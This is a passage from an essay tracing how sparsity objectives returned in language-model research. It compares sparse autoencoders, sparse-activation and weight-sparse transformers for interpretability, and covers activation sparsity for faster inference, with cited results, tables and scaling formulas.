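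Bricken and colleagues trained even sparser models, including ones in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since a feature can't be a combination of neurons if only one is active, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a small example. Suppose each text contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. The model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct token.

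- If the neuron switches on only for A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is ¾ × log 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that a model trained to predict tokens generally achieves lower loss by representing many features ambiguously than by representing a few clearly, however sparse its activations are. Training therefore favors ambiguous neurons. The researchers had at first expected that enforcing sparse activations would work but make the model perform much worse. Their experiments convinced them that it would not make neurons fully interpretable, however much performance they gave up.

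### Sparse autoencoders on finished models

They therefore turned to decomposing a network after training. Here, a sparse autoencoder takes the activations of a finished model as its input, instead of images. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feedforward layer and recorded those neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens. Their autoencoders decomposed the 512 activations into between 512 and 131,072 features. The objective was squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the hidden layer, almost exactly the combination that vision researchers had dropped a decade earlier.

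The transformer was trained only to predict text, with no sparsity penalty, and the autoencoder took the transformer's activations as input without changing them. Researchers could therefore use a sparsity objective without making the transformer any less accurate. The autoencoder's squared error also avoids the problem in the four-feature example, because it doesn't reward ambiguous features in the same way.

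Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods that search for the best code for each input before settling on an encoder that needs only one pass. One reason was that an autoencoder could easily handle billions of examples. The other was that an iterative search might be too powerful and find features that the transformer cannot extract from its own activations. The computation required for iterative sparse coding had already been a drawback in vision, and it remained one despite far better hardware.

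The method spread quickly to large models, and researchers revised the penalty in ways that would have been familiar in 2012. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that the L1 penalty shrinks active features, and that newer designs separate the choice of active features from their size. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the same criticism and a similar change in their spike-and-slab model. Another design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the K largest values. It resembles the limit on active units in the Boltzmann machines of Swersky and colleagues. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both that work and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the 2024 paper that introduced TopK for language models.

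The revival of sparsity objectives is the best evidence for the interpretability explanation. They returned when researchers adopted a goal that accuracy doesn't measure, and they were used where they couldn't reduce accuracy. The revival also shows that researchers could use these objectives without an agreed score, the lack of which had been a problem before 2012. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that they could use as others use test error, and they continued their work even though they found nothing satisfactory.

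Researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders serve the goal well. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found mixed results. In one test of switching a model's output to a chosen language, steering with features from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, while steering with a simple average difference between activations scored 84.5. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Barez and colleagues report that simple classifiers trained on labeled examples often detect known concepts better than sparse autoencoders do, although the classifiers can't discover unknown ones.

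In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the extra step of training a sparse autoencoder is always necessary. They found that a model's own feedforward neurons give as sparse a description of its computation as a sparse autoencoder does, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. These doubts are more about the value of sparse autoencoders than about the historical argument, since researchers can revive a method for a new goal before they know how well it works.

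### Language models with few active neurons

Some researchers have gone back to building sparsity into the model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small five-layer models on simple children's stories. In each feedforward layer of their main model, only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons can pass on a value for any one token, and the rest are set to zero.

An automated test measured readability. A language model describes the passages in which a neuron is most active, then uses only that description to predict which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly, averaged over 100 neurons. Guessing would give 0.5.

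| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone explains only a small part of the gain. The dense models used ReLUs, but the natural sparsity this produced didn't make their neurons readable. The sparse model's predictions were also easier to trace. For a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95%, with a median of 12.

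The sparse model paid for this in size. It needed feedforward layers eight times as wide as those of a dense model with the same loss. Across 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss L roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ × K⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵

where M is the width of the feedforward layers as a multiple of 256 and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide compensates for it.

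These results can be reconciled with those of Bricken and colleagues, who found polysemantic neurons even with extreme sparsity. In the four-feature example, the neuron is ambiguous because the features have only one neuron to share. Features have less need to share neurons when a layer has thousands of them and the subject is narrow, like children's stories. The automated test is also lenient, since it favors passages in which the neuron is strongly active and so has some of the weakness that Elhage and colleagues found in their own measure. Sparsity and width together seem able to make most neurons in a small model readable, but nobody knows yet what this would take in a large one.

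Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, report less encouraging results with larger models and ordinary web text. They applied the limit to the values each layer passes to the next, allowing 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 to be nonzero. They kept the last two layers dense and phased in the limit over the first fifth of training. The table shows results for 24-layer models. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

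| Test | Dense, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | Sparse, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new text | 11.76 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 31.61% | 38.81% | 35.11% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 56.27% | 64.06% | 32.62% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 32.11% | 37.49% | 27.90% |

Under the constraint, accuracy on the science questions fell by half, to not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. That is hard to reconcile with Takahashi and colleagues' claim that the constraint does not materially degrade performance. Doubling the sparse model's width brought its perplexity to about that of the narrow dense model, but its accuracy on the questions did not recover.

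In return, individual neurons became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each neuron's activity was spread over the vocabulary. The entropy was mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the dense models and between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers. If these are natural logarithms, an entropy of 9 corresponds to an even spread over about 8,100 tokens, and 6.5 to about 670. They also found a neuron for the concept of work, and could make the model write about work by increasing that neuron's activation.

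These models are much sparser than the vision networks that a penalty had not harmed. Those networks had at most about 85% zeros, while the sparse layers of Takahashi and colleagues have about 97% at the larger width, and those of Korznikov and colleagues have 99.9%. Making neurons readable may therefore require more sparsity than a network can have without performing worse. In that case, a vision researcher who added a mild L1 penalty in 2012 would have seen little improvement in either performance or readability.

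### Sparse weights

A network can also have sparse weights, meaning that most of its connections are missing. This differs from having sparse activations, because a neuron with few connections can still be active for every input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

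They judged a model's readability by the size of its circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of the network that can still do a given task when everything outside it is frozen at its average value. For 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the correct bracket, they compared sparse and dense models with about the same loss on ordinary code. The circuits in the sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense models.

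Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. One model used 12 components and 9 connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark, and another recorded whether it was single or double. An attention head then copied the type to the end of the text.

The drawback here is extra computation rather than lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. As in 2012, hardware handles dense matrices far more efficiently than sparse ones. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

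Gao and colleagues combined sparse weights with a mild limit on activations, allowing a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and interpretability, but too much made it worse. Activations also became sparser on their own as the weights became sparser. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study of such models, found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights had a recognizable role even when examined one at a time, far more than in dense models.

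A third variant limits how many other tokens each attention head can attend to, instead of constraining weights or activations. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned a trained language model this way, that its performance stayed close to the original's, and that its computations became easier to trace.

OpenAI and others have trained sparse models for research because they wanted interpretability, which supports the explanation based on goals. But interpretability has not been a strong enough reason to use the same design in models meant to be as capable as possible. Even if more researchers had wanted interpretability in 2012, a team trying to win ImageNet might still have left out the sparsity term.

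### Zeros that save time

Other researchers want sparse activations for speed, and they start from the many zeros that ReLU or squared ReLU already produces in language models. *BitSparse* (2026) tracks a 162-million-parameter model during training with no sparsity term. About 50% of its feedforward activations were zero at the start, and the share soon rose to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, a fully trained model with 8 billion parameters, the share was 92.7% and hardly varied between batches of text. That is well above the level at which the small MNIST networks of Glorot and colleagues began to lose accuracy, so the tolerable share of zeros depends on the network.

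Zero activations are easier to exploit in a language model than in AlexNet. A convolutional network applies each filter at many positions, so a zero at one position doesn't remove the need to read that filter's weights from memory. A language model serving one user generates one token at a time and spends most of that time reading weights. If a neuron's activation is zero, the program can skip reading the neuron's outgoing weights, and if the zero is predicted in advance, the program can skip the incoming weights too.

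It is difficult to know in advance which neurons matter. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that computing the activations takes more than two thirds of the work in a feedforward layer, so many methods train a small additional network to make the prediction. Special software is also necessary. *La RoSA* (2025) states that sparse activations alone don't speed up a model, and describes a GPU program that stores each neuron's weights next to each other in memory.

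*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) gives measured speedups for feedforward layers in which 90% of the activations are zero:

| Hardware | Standard gate | Gate with fewer parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 2.06 times | 3.31 times |
| Ordinary processor | 1.53 times | 1.88 times |

The gate determines which of the layer's neurons are active. Skipping 90% of the work would ideally make a layer ten times as fast, so most of the possible gain is still lost. The whole model speeds up less than its feedforward layers do. According to *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), these layers account for up to 80% of the operations in large models. If they also took 80% of the time, a layer speedup of 3.31 would make the model about 2.3 times as fast, and one of 2.06 about 1.7 times as fast.

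The advantage shrinks when a system handles several tokens together, because it can skip only the neurons that are inactive for all of them. In a model with 5.8 billion parameters and a target of 90% zeros, 81.4% of the neurons were inactive for all of 4 consecutive tokens and 74.2% for all of 8. If each token used a random tenth of the neurons, the figures would be about 66% and 43%, so neighboring tokens evidently share many neurons. Vision networks in 2012 trained on batches of many images, each with many positions, so they could hardly have skipped any neurons.

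Some developers now add a sparsity objective to get more zeros than training alone produces. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes language models trained with an L1 penalty on their activations, as Glorot and colleagues had done, and GPU programs that exploit the zeros during both training and inference. The recommended coefficient is a cautious 0.00002, a fifth of the highest one tested. In the most heavily penalized model, the two main multiplications in almost every feedforward layer took a negligible share of the computing time. One remaining difficulty is that some tokens activate more than ten times as many neurons as the average token.

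The L1 penalty's return for this purpose means that the computation explanation accounts for a small part of its decline after all. In 2012, researchers who saw no gain in accuracy from the penalty got no gain in speed to compensate.
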